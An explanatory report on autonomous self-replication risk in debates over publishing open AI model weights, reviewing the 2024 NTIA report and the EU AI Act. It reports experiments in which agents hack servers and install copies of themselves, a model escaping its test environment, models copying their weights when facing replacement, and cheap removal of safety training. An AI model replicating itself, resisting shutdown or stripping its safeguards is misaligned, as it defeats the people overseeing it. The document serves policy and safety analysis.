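# Autonomous replication risk in public policy debates over open-weight AI releases

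## What autonomous replication is and why published weights matter to it

The AI models behind current chatbots and software agents consist mostly of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, though most developers release them without the training code or data.

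Governments have had to decide whether developers may publish the weights of their most capable models. Much of the debate is about people misusing a model. A smaller and more contested part is about autonomous replication, or self-replication, in which an AI system gets a working copy of itself running on another computer without human help. A system that could do this repeatedly, on machines it had rented or broken into, might keep running after everyone responsible for it wanted it to stop.

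### Four terms

Definitions of replication differ in how much the system must do. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, require it to produce a running, separate copy with the same functions on a device it can already reach. "Running" means the copy answers requests, so moving files is not enough, and "separate" means it keeps working after someone switches off the original.

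METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, used a stricter definition. Its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a cluster of abilities: making money, turning money into computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and recognising when a plan has failed and trying another. A system that copies itself onto a borrowed server meets the first definition but may fall far short of METR's. People who accept the same experimental results can therefore still disagree about whether models "can self-replicate".

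Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's secure storage, is a narrower act than autonomous replication. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left it out of their threshold so that the measure would still bound the risk after the weights were leaked or stolen. When a developer publishes a model's weights, they are outside its control from the day of release, as they would be after a leak or theft.

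Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It lists replication as one of seven contributing capabilities, alongside deception and evading oversight. Replication and loss of control can occur separately, because a system could copy itself and still be easy to find and stop, and people could lose control of a system that never copies itself by handing over decisions they no longer understand.

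The remaining distinction is between capability, which is whether a system can do something if it tries, and propensity, which is whether it tends to try. Experimenters sometimes separate the two by intervening during a test. When a model refused a step in METR's 2023 tests, which measured only capability, a human overseer replaced "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the run continue.

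### What a replicating system needs, and what publication changes

To start running on a new machine and stay there, a system needs its weights, enough computing power to run them, a working installation, money or stolen access, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down. Publishing the weights affects some of these needs much more than others.

Published weights matter most clearly because a closed model would have to steal its own from guarded servers before it could copy itself. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *but have the weights left the server* argued over whether the weights could have gone too. Several thought it unlikely, arguing that the model probably runs on a separate computer from the one where the agent executes code, and that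 developers limit how much data can leave the model's computer. Others replied that OpenAI should have to prove this. One participant suggested that the agent's control program could escape alone and use stolen credentials to keep calling the model on OpenAI's own servers.

The developer can still stop that last kind of escape. If OpenAI shuts down the server behind a closed model, the original and its replica stop together, which is mainly why Pan and colleagues chose downloadable models for their experiments. Open weights don't have to be stolen, and their developer can't shut down copies this way. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed agents to break into a server and set up a copy of a model there. Most successful agents transferred the files, about 119 gigabytes for the largest model. A few found that the same model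 was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there without anyone suggesting it.

Published weights also make installation easier. The system has to put the weights in place, then start the program that serves the model and the agent program that lets the model run commands. Air and colleagues used open-source agent programs for their open-weight models. A stolen frontier model might need specialised infrastructure that few outsiders have.

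Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they surround closed models with filters and monitoring. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone running an open-weight model can turn the external filters off. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues also removed protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, but the developer can close that service.

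A model whose weights are published still needs computing power to replicate itself. The largest open model that Air and colleagues tested runs on two H100 processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Two smaller models each run on a single A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, but that fraction is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

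Someone has to pay for those hours of computing, or a system has to take them without permission. Renting requires an account, and in early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still listed cloud companies' identity checks among the steps that models could not reliably pass. Publishing a model's weights does not help it pass these checks, though a human accomplice can.

Publishing a model's weights affects a copy's survival more than any other part of replication except theft. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report is downloaded more than three million times a month. Stopping a copy is then up to whoever controls the machine it runs on, such as a cloud company, a university,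 or a business that may not know it has an intruder. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, odd patterns of processor use and network scanning as signs to look for, but note that legitimate AI work produces many of the same signals.

### A person's worm and a system's own escape

Policy texts often fail to distinguish between two ways an AI system could come to spread itself. A person could deliberately release an agent whose task is to spread, as criminals already do with computer worms. Or a system could copy itself without being instructed to, because copying helps it achieve a goal in a way nobody intended.

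Air and colleagues expect state-aligned groups and criminals to have reasons to release self-replicating AI deliberately, such as espionage, sanctions evasion or keeping a foothold in a compromised network. The *International AI Safety Report* adds people who think less human control would be good, including some who have grown attached to AI systems and want to free them from restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists deliberate human release of highly agentic systems as a way to lose control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), however, covers only loss of control that no human intended. A finding about deliberate release can easily be misreported as one about unintended loss of control, or the reverse.

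When someone deliberately sets a model to replicate, the model's own tendency to do so hardly matters. That person provides the goal and the first machine, and can retrain a model that refuses. Published weights provide nearly everything else, so the risk depends on how capable the model is and how many machines are available to infect.

The second route requires a model to have a propensity to replicate, and the evidence for one is weaker. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their weights after learning that their developers would replace or retrain them, but they also report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. In theory, training for long tasks may produce this propensity as a by-product, because an agent with a long task does better if it stays running and holds more resources. A closed frontier system with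 the propensity would still have to get its weights out of its developer's systems and find hardware large enough to run them. An open-weight model doesn't face the first obstacle because its weights are already public, and it may also be running on a private computer that nobody is monitoring.

A developer can check that its closed model never tries to replicate, and that result is useful as long as the developer controls the model's training. If the weights are published, the result describes only the version that was released, because someone else can change the model's behavior a week later. Risk assessments of open-weight models therefore have to rely mostly on tests of whether the model is able to replicate.

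### METR's scenario and the condition for growth

METR described the second danger as a threat in its own right in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), which concerns agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Its central argument, in the passage that Pan and colleagues quote, is that misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals conflict with what people intend, can do only limited harm while people can easily catch them and switch them off. METR argues that replication removes this limit and so increases the damage they could do.

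Under METR's 2023 definition, a system replicates autonomously by earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of itself and adapting. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that if a system could do this, evaluators would have to consider thousands or millions of copies running for years. Those copies could pay for more copies, improve their own software or run fraud and extortion at scale. The agents tested in the same paper completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and METR judged the failed tasks considerably easier than replicating in the wild. It also warned that the tests did not set an upper limit on what the models could do, because better software around the same model, or further training, could produce a more capable agent.

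*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a later METR estimate that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks about 2 hours 17 minutes long. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length doubles roughly every four months. If the trend held, models would succeed half the time on forty-hour tasks around the end of 2026.

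The population of copies grows only if each copy starts, on average, more than one new working copy before someone shuts it down. If that average, R, is 1.2, a hundred copies lead to 120 in the next generation and about 619 after ten generations. If R is 0.8, the tenth generation has only about 11.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) models the spread of malicious instructions between AI trading agents as R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read a message and p is the chance that a reader obeys it and passes it on. The same formula can be applied to replication, although no weights are copied in the trading case. For replication, k is the number of machines a copy tries before shutdown, and p is the chance that a try produces a working copy. Defenders can try to reduce either number.

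In experiments by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Ten days leaves time for at least 240 tries in a row, so R would exceed 1 if more than one try in 240 worked. This is not a forecast, because the agent in the experiments already had the address of a server with suitable processors and a planted weakness. Outside the experiments, it would have to find such servers, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck, and the easy ones would run out as copies took them over.

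A single A100 costs $24 to $48 a day at the prices above. A copy that pays for its own computing has to earn that much to keep running, and about twice as much to support a second copy until the second earns its own income.

Luck also matters while there are few copies. Suppose the number of new copies each copy makes varies randomly around an average of 1.2, following the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. A line that begins with one copy then dies out about 69% of the time, but ten separate lines all die out only about 2% of the time. Once weights are public, anyone can start another line, so a failed outbreak is less reassuring than it would be if the model had escaped once from a laboratory.

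### Three ways for policy to treat the risk

A government can treat self-replication as speculative, meaning that it mentions the danger but judges the evidence too thin to justify any duty on the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* criticizes AI policy circles for often treating loss of control this way, as something close to science fiction. Uuk and colleagues also grade the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative", but they mean that the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025. They advise regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to divert resources to it from better-evidenced risks.

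Another approach is to require developers to test for autonomous replication, and perhaps report the results, without any rule that a particular result blocks publication. Ministers at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit gave this approach some support when they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability or propensity to replicate without human approval.

The most demanding policy approach treats autonomous replication as grounds for restricting release. It requires a release threshold, a stated level of capability or risk above which a developer may not publish weights, or may publish them only with added safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a version of this, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Setting the threshold is hard. The *International AI Safety Report* finds it difficult to determine when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control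 to warrant mandatory measures.

Whether to publish a model's weights depends largely on marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what closed models and other existing technology already pose. If a capable open model is already in circulation, releasing another of similar strength adds little. But the *International AI Safety Report* notes that when each release is judged this way, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Assessments of open-weight models also need to come before release to affect the decision to publish. A regulator that finds a problem in a closed model after launch can order its developer to withdraw it, but such an order can't recall weights that others have already downloaded.

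## The 2024 NTIA report: self-replication set aside as speculative

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which instructed the Commerce Department to study AI models with widely available weights and advise the President on how to respond. The department assigned the study to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which published the result the following July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

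NTIA advised against restricting weights for the time being. It discussed self-replication in a single endnote, where it called the risk speculative.

### The order's three example dangers

The order was about "dual-use foundation models", and NTIA reproduces the definition in its glossary. Such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

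The definition gives three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control or oversight through "deception or obfuscation".

That wording does not mention self-replication, which NTIA added when explaining what evading control could involve. The addition makes sense because a developer cannot control a copy running on someone else's machine, even if the copy deceives nobody.

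The definition includes easily modified models even if the developer has added safeguards, so a model that refuses to copy itself can still qualify. But it excludes small models, which matter for replication risk because they are the cheapest to run and so the easiest to spread. NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the cut-off and acknowledged that excluding smaller models was a problem. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks, and NTIA thought the size needed for advanced capabilities might keep falling.

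Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, commented on the definition in an annotated copy of the order that CNAS (2023) published days after the signing. He called the dangers of weapons, cyberattack and evasion of control all "somewhat speculative", and added that the best models already showed early forms of these abilities. On that reading, all three dangers deserved equal caution and attention.

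### What NTIA asked and what commenters answered

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26 and accepted responses until March 27. The notice quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops before its three examples, one of which is evasion of human control.

None of the notice's nine numbered questions mentions loss of control or self-replication. The security question was about new ways that states or other actors could use published weights. A commenter could have answered it by describing a person who releases a self-spreading agent, but a system that copies itself without instructions doesn't fit the question. NTIA also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public, meaning control over the files. Commenters could raise any topic under the last question, on "other issues".

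NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. None of the passages it quotes from the comments discusses a model copying itself or people losing control of one. The closest is Microsoft's remark that unmanaged risks could include a foreign state stealing an advanced model. The commenters did argue over several questions that the replication risk depends on, such as whether a release can be undone, how long safeguards last, and how much evidence would justify a restriction.

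Companies and groups that publish, host or support open models mostly argued that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions. GitHub, the code-sharing platform, said so directly. Databricks, which develops open models, wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level" and thought a ban would create the biggest risks. Meta asked NTIA to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also wanted the debate to focus on marginal risk, and warned policymakers not to ignore benefits that nobody could yet foresee. Hugging Face wrote that "in most cases" the risks of open weights resemble those of any other part of a software system. That comparison is weak for a replicating agent, because ordinary software components don't try another route when blocked.

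Other commenters emphasised the control developers lose when they publish a model's weights. OpenAI described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. The same reasoning applies to a model copy that no person is directing. NTIA also concluded from the episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. OpenAI said only that "catastrophic" risks from future systems were inherently uncertain and that scholars disagreed about how likely and how soon they were.

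Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, pointed out that nobody can reverse a release and that monitoring afterwards is difficult. Anthony Barrett noted that others can fairly easily remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. He proposed that developers first offer restricted access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appeared over a sufficient period. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, writing about biological risks, wanted the government to prepare export controls so that it could act quickly if they became necessary, but did not ask for them to be imposed immediately. NTIA's eventual recommendation resembles the Center's position.

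In its endnotes, NTIA also quotes two organisations that campaign on extreme AI risks, but on other subjects: the Future of Life Institute on the many degrees of openness between fully open and fully closed, and the Center for AI Policy on how far open models lag behind closed ones. NTIA quotes no comment from Anthropic and cites the company only for its published safety framework.

### The marginal-risk test

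Many commenters on both sides asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make the best-known version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which NTIA cites throughout. They argue that a possible misuse of an open model justifies restricting it only if one can show that a person could not do much the same with a closed model or with existing technology such as a search engine.

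NTIA applied the argument to several kinds of misuse. For cyberattacks, it noted that powerful hacking tools are already free online and that attackers may not want to spend time adapting a language model. For disinformation, it reported the view that distributing false material is harder than producing it, so cheaper production may change little. But the argument doesn't always favour openness. NTIA found that open models add to the risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, citing Kapoor and colleagues.

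Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from "intentional misuse". This definition covers a person who deliberately releases a replicating agent, but not a system that copies itself in pursuit of some other goal, since nobody intends that harm. NTIA quotes this wording in its chapter on risks to society, but its own general definition has no such limit, so unintended loss of control was eligible for analysis under it.

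NTIA set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal:

- The risk differs in size between models with published weights and models without them.
- Dual-use foundation models pose more of the risk than smaller AI models and non-AI technology do.
- The risk comes from future releases, over and above weights that are already public.

NTIA did not apply these conditions to self-replication, but they could be applied to it. Open and closed models differ because a closed model's weights are guarded.

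The comparison with other technology is less clear. Computer worms have spread without AI for decades, so a replicating model adds to the danger only if it can do things a worm cannot, such as finding a new way into a network after defenders close the old one. The comparison with smaller models can also produce an odd result. If a model with 8 billion parameters could replicate as well as one with 80 billion, replication would not count as a marginal risk of the larger model, however serious it was.

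The condition about future releases matters most for timing. A restriction is most valuable before the first model that can replicate itself is made public, but at that point nobody has evidence from an open model to support the restriction.

NTIA recognised this difficulty in general terms. It observed that most research on model capabilities uses models that developers have already released, and that such research can't measure in advance what a future release will add. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models concerned. It also rejected one misuse of the marginal-risk argument, writing that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

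### Endnote 7

The public safety chapter covers "two discrete public safety risks", weapons and cyberattack, which are the first two examples in the order's definition. NTIA dealt with evasion of human control in endnote 7, attached to the glossary definition.

In the endnote, NTIA called loss of control an "as-yet speculative risk" and named deception, obfuscation and self-replication as ways it could happen. It thought that harm from loss of control would probably require capabilities beyond those of any known system, as well as more permissions and resources than people were giving AI at the time. It also noted that agents able to act in the world still could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own.

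NTIA based the last of these points on an article from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The article reported that agents built on language models had succeeded in Minecraft and other virtual worlds, but were mostly too unreliable for real use. Much of the research at the time aimed to get them to do narrow jobs such as booking flights. NTIA also cited a 2023 survey by Xi and colleagues to show that building capable agents was still an active research goal.

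NTIA then conceded that open models introduce "unique considerations". People can strip out superficial safeguards, customise a model and experiment with it. They can also run it with extra permissions and in settings that its developer did not intend. NTIA ended the endnote by saying that agent research was too early for it to discuss these risks meaningfully in more depth.

The concession weakens one of NTIA's reasons, that loss of control would require broad permissions. A company that runs a closed model can reduce the risk by granting few permissions, but whoever downloads an open model decides what it may do, and some people will let it run commands, spend money and use the internet unsupervised. Lack of capability is therefore the only one of NTIA's reasons that applies equally to open models.

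NTIA does not name AI self-replication anywhere else in the report. Another endnote describes how computer viruses replicate by inserting their code into other programs, but this only defines ordinary malware. The report briefly mentions human control in three other places.

In the chapter on public safety, NTIA discusses how open weights benefit safety research but warns that malicious actors could misuse models and make highly capable systems harder to control. It cites a study of models trained to behave deceptively and METR's guidance on measuring how much a model improves through further work after training. In summing up the risks and benefits, NTIA asks, but does not answer, whether open weights help safety research more than they add "new misuse or control risks".

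The remaining mention, in endnote 265, is in a reply to commenters who had argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, much as some courts have found that it protects the publication of computer source code. NTIA wrote that a restriction would face fewer legal challenges if it rested on something other than expression, and gave the example of a model's "demonstrated capability to evade human control". NTIA thus used a danger it had considered too speculative to discuss as its example of a relatively safe legal basis for restricting weights. Because the capability must be "demonstrated", the government would need test results showing that a model could evade control.

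### Monitoring now, with the power to restrict later

NTIA considered three policies for the government: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring the field and preparing to respond, or accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring. It found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be.

NTIA opposed immediate restrictions partly because they would slow research, including safety research, and could push investment and talent to more permissive countries. They would also achieve little if other countries capable of building such models kept publishing them. A ban would also cut off the evidence that open models generate, which NTIA wanted. It opposed simply promoting openness because the government would then be less able to notice a serious risk or act on it.

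NTIA recommends that officials collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if a threshold is crossed. For each risk, including unlikely ones, they would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. NTIA's examples of technical indicators include the ability of AI agents to "manipulate the external environment", which is the closest the report comes to an indicator for replication.

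Some of the indicators would be "leading indicators", which give early warning of what open models will be able to do. The most important is the performance of the best closed models, because open models tend to match them later. NTIA therefore recommended audits of certain closed models, especially those stronger than any open one, and expected the new US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release.

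NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the delay between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. Officials have that long to act, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove the capability from circulation. Commenters disagreed about how long the delay is. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company that builds AI for clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought it was shrinking, because an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, while Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

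If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could forbid a developer to distribute a model at all, allow the public to use it only on the developer's servers, or require hosting platforms to keep certain weights off their sites. NTIA held that any of these restrictions would be justified only if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible sources of authority but did not examine either in detail.

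The government also lacked the means to carry out the plan. NTIA wrote that the United States did not have the capacity to monitor many of the risks from foundation models and respond to them effectively, and much of its recommendation was about building that capacity.

### The monitoring template, filled in for self-replication

NTIA included one worked template in an appendix to show how officials might reach a decision. It concerns a malicious person using AI to build a weapon, and it uses two indicators. The first is how much expertise the person still needs with the model's help, ranging from a specialised doctorate to an average adult's knowledge. The second is where the person can get the materials, ranging from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. A grid combines the two and lists possible responses in each cell. For example, if someone with a specialised master's degree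 could make the weapon with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

The same method works for self-replication. The version below is an illustration and does not come from NTIA. Its first indicator is how much of the job the strongest tested model can do without help. The second is the hardware that one copy needs, which takes the place of the weapon materials. The possible responses are:

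- 0: keep testing, and do nothing else.
- 1: restrict publication of weights for models of this strength.
- 2: require cloud companies to check who rents powerful processors and to look for unauthorised models.
- 3: help the owners of ordinary computers to fix security flaws and detect intruders.

| Hardware one copy needs | Fails to copy itself even when given access to a machine | Copies itself to a machine it can already reach | Also finds new machines and breaks in or rents them | Also pays its costs and recovers from shutdowns |
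|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large specialised cluster | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| One server with data-centre processors | 0 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Ordinary personal computer | 0 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 1 |

Restricting weights becomes an option for less capable models as the hardware needed to run them becomes more common. A model that needs a large cluster can run in only a few places, and the companies that own them can watch for it, but nobody can ask every owner of a personal computer to do the same. NTIA's weapons grid follows similar logic. Where the materials are already heavily regulated but an average person could build the weapon with AI, the only response it lists is to restrict the models.

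Evaluators would have to decide what counts as success. A single working copy in many attempts may be enough, because a replicating system can keep trying. The timings from Air and colleagues imply that a success rate of about one in 240 would be enough for a copy to replace itself, and small tests can't detect rates that low. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 240 with the same confidence would take about 718 failures in a row.

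Evaluators would also need to remove the model's refusals and give it good agent software before testing it. They would need to test the best closed models as well as open ones, so that they had the results before an open model caught up.

Even then there might not be enough time. Suppose a closed model reaches the third column and evaluators need two months to confirm it. NTIA's own study took about nine months from the order to the report, and a new rule might take as long, so the restriction would take effect 11 months after the model reached that column. That would be seven months before an equally capable open model is released if open models lag by 18 months, but five months after if they lag by six. A threshold is therefore useful only if officials have prepared the response before a model crosses it.

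### Whether "speculative" was fair in July 2024

The word "speculative" was reasonable as a description of what AI systems could do at the time. The most direct evidence came from METR's 2023 tests, in which agents fell far short of replicating. In the illustrative grid above, those agents are in the first column, where the response is to keep testing, which is close to what NTIA recommended for open models in general.

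NTIA's decision to leave the subject there is harder to defend. It treated the lack of present capability as a reason to stop analysing loss of control, but as a reason to study weapons further. It found that no current model gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did, with a possible exception for protein-folding tools. It still analysed the weapons risk at length, with subsections on who could get access to a model, how easily it could spread and what research was missing.

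Differences between the two might explain this. Government agencies have worked on weapons for decades and know what a person needs to build one, so they have something to measure a model against. Nobody had comparable experience with replicating AI. NTIA also had a short deadline and a very broad subject, and its public notice had not asked about loss of control. But the monitoring plan was meant for this kind of uncertainty. NTIA told the government to keep files on unlikely risks, and the definition at the center of the study already included evasion of control.

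The evidence on agents was also more mixed than endnote 7 suggests. Elsewhere in the report, NTIA cites early 2024 research by Fang and colleagues, who found that some closed models could hack websites without human guidance, and a second paper from the same group on agents that exploit publicly known software flaws. Hacking a website is much easier than sustaining a population of copies, but it is one way a replicating system could get onto new machines. NTIA counted this evidence under cyberattack and did not connect it with self-replication.

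The endnote also omits METR's 2023 replication tests, which addressed its subject far more directly than the article about Minecraft and booking flights. The tests would have supported NTIA's view that models lacked the ability, and would have provided a list of tasks to use as indicators. Governments had already taken up the subject in the ministers' statement at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two months before NTIA published its report.

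Later experiments made the omission more important. In 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that open-weight models had copied themselves to a device they could already reach, which corresponds to the second column of the grid. Those models were already public, so restricting their weights was no longer an option. Although the results don't show that NTIA misjudged the models of July 2024, they show how quickly a government could need the indicators and prepared responses that NTIA had recommended for other risks.

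### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its report. NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and the revocation removed two measures that its monitoring plan relied on. The order had required developers of certain powerful models to give the government their safety test results, which NTIA considered a significant step towards better evidence. It had also started a federal effort to hire AI specialists, which NTIA wanted to continue.

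The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, brought back some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 order expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models for national security purposes, but does not require developers to obtain a licence or clearance before release.

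## The EU AI Act: self-replication named as a risk, open models partly exempt

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, days after NTIA published its report. The Act lists self-replication among the possible dangers of general-purpose AI models. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such dangers, even if they publish the weights. But it does not set a test result that would bar a developer from publishing them.

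### Recital 110 and the source of its wording

An EU law opens with numbered recitals that give the legislators' reasons, followed by articles that create rights and duties. Courts and regulators use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital can't add a duty that isn't in the articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble, which contains the recitals, has no binding legal force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions.

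The Act mentions self-replication only in a recital. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition, lists risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The list also includes weapons, offensive hacking and interference with critical infrastructure, and has a separate entry for intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. The replication entry applies regardless of intent, so it covers both a worm that a person releases and a system that copies itself unprompted.

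The drafters credited the list to unnamed "international approaches". The closest match is the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, issued on 30 October 2023, which lists replication in the same words. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies that July contain a very similar phrase. Both documents called for companies to consider replication when testing their models. Executive Order 14110, issued the same day as the G7 code, did not include replication in its definition of dangerous models.

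Recital 110 also lists conditions that affect the size of a systemic risk, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the developer releases and distributes it, and whether others can remove its guardrails. A developer who follows the recital would therefore treat publishing the weights as part of the risk and would not assume that trained refusals will last.

### Which models have systemic risk

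The Act's safety duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in its *Article 55*, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

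Self-replication fits some of this definition easily. A harm can be reasonably foreseeable before any system is able to cause it, so NTIA's reason for setting the subject aside would not be decisive in the EU. It is less clear that the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If much less advanced models can copy themselves, a developer could argue that replication isn't specific to those capabilities.

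In practice, the first test is the amount of computing used in training. Under *Article 51* (European Commission edition), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, when there is no model yet to test for self-replication. But it measures general capability only indirectly, and the ability to replicate even less directly. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

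A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or will cross it, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The duties apply while the Commission considers the evidence and end for that model if it agrees, according to the Commission's published FAQ. Safety measures generally don't count as a rebuttal, so a developer generally can't leave the category by training its model to refuse to copy itself.

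A developer could still use the rebuttal to keep a model that can replicate itself out of the category. Open models tend to trail closed ones, so the developer of an open model may be able to show truthfully that it is less capable than the leading models. That would not show that the model is unable to install itself on another server. As the best models improve, a model can fall further behind them without losing any ability to replicate.

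The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission says in its answers that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. Both matter for replication, so designation is the most likely way for a small model that can replicate to come under the safety duties.

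### What open-source developers are excused from

Every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has some duties under *Article 53*, again in the European Commission's edition. It must:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
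- publish a summary of the training content.

Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source developers from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. *Recital 104* explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

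To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission explained how it interprets these conditions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a licence fails if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it limits the number of users. Meta's Llama licences have such a limit, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model. But a licence may include proportionate, non-discriminatory restrictions on dangerous uses. A developer could therefore forbid people to build self-spreading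 agents and still qualify, although the ban would not stop people who ignore the licence.

Below the systemic-risk category, the Act does not require developers to test open or closed models for dangerous abilities, so the exemption does not remove any such duty. Its one indirect effect is that a developer who tests an exempt model for self-replication does not have to record the result in documentation for the authorities, although the developer of a similar closed model would have to.

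The exemption was meant to spare developers from documenting what they had already made public, and it does not cover models with systemic risk. Legislators wrote in Recital 104 that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such models from the Act's other duties. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study its ability to replicate, but also lets them use that ability.

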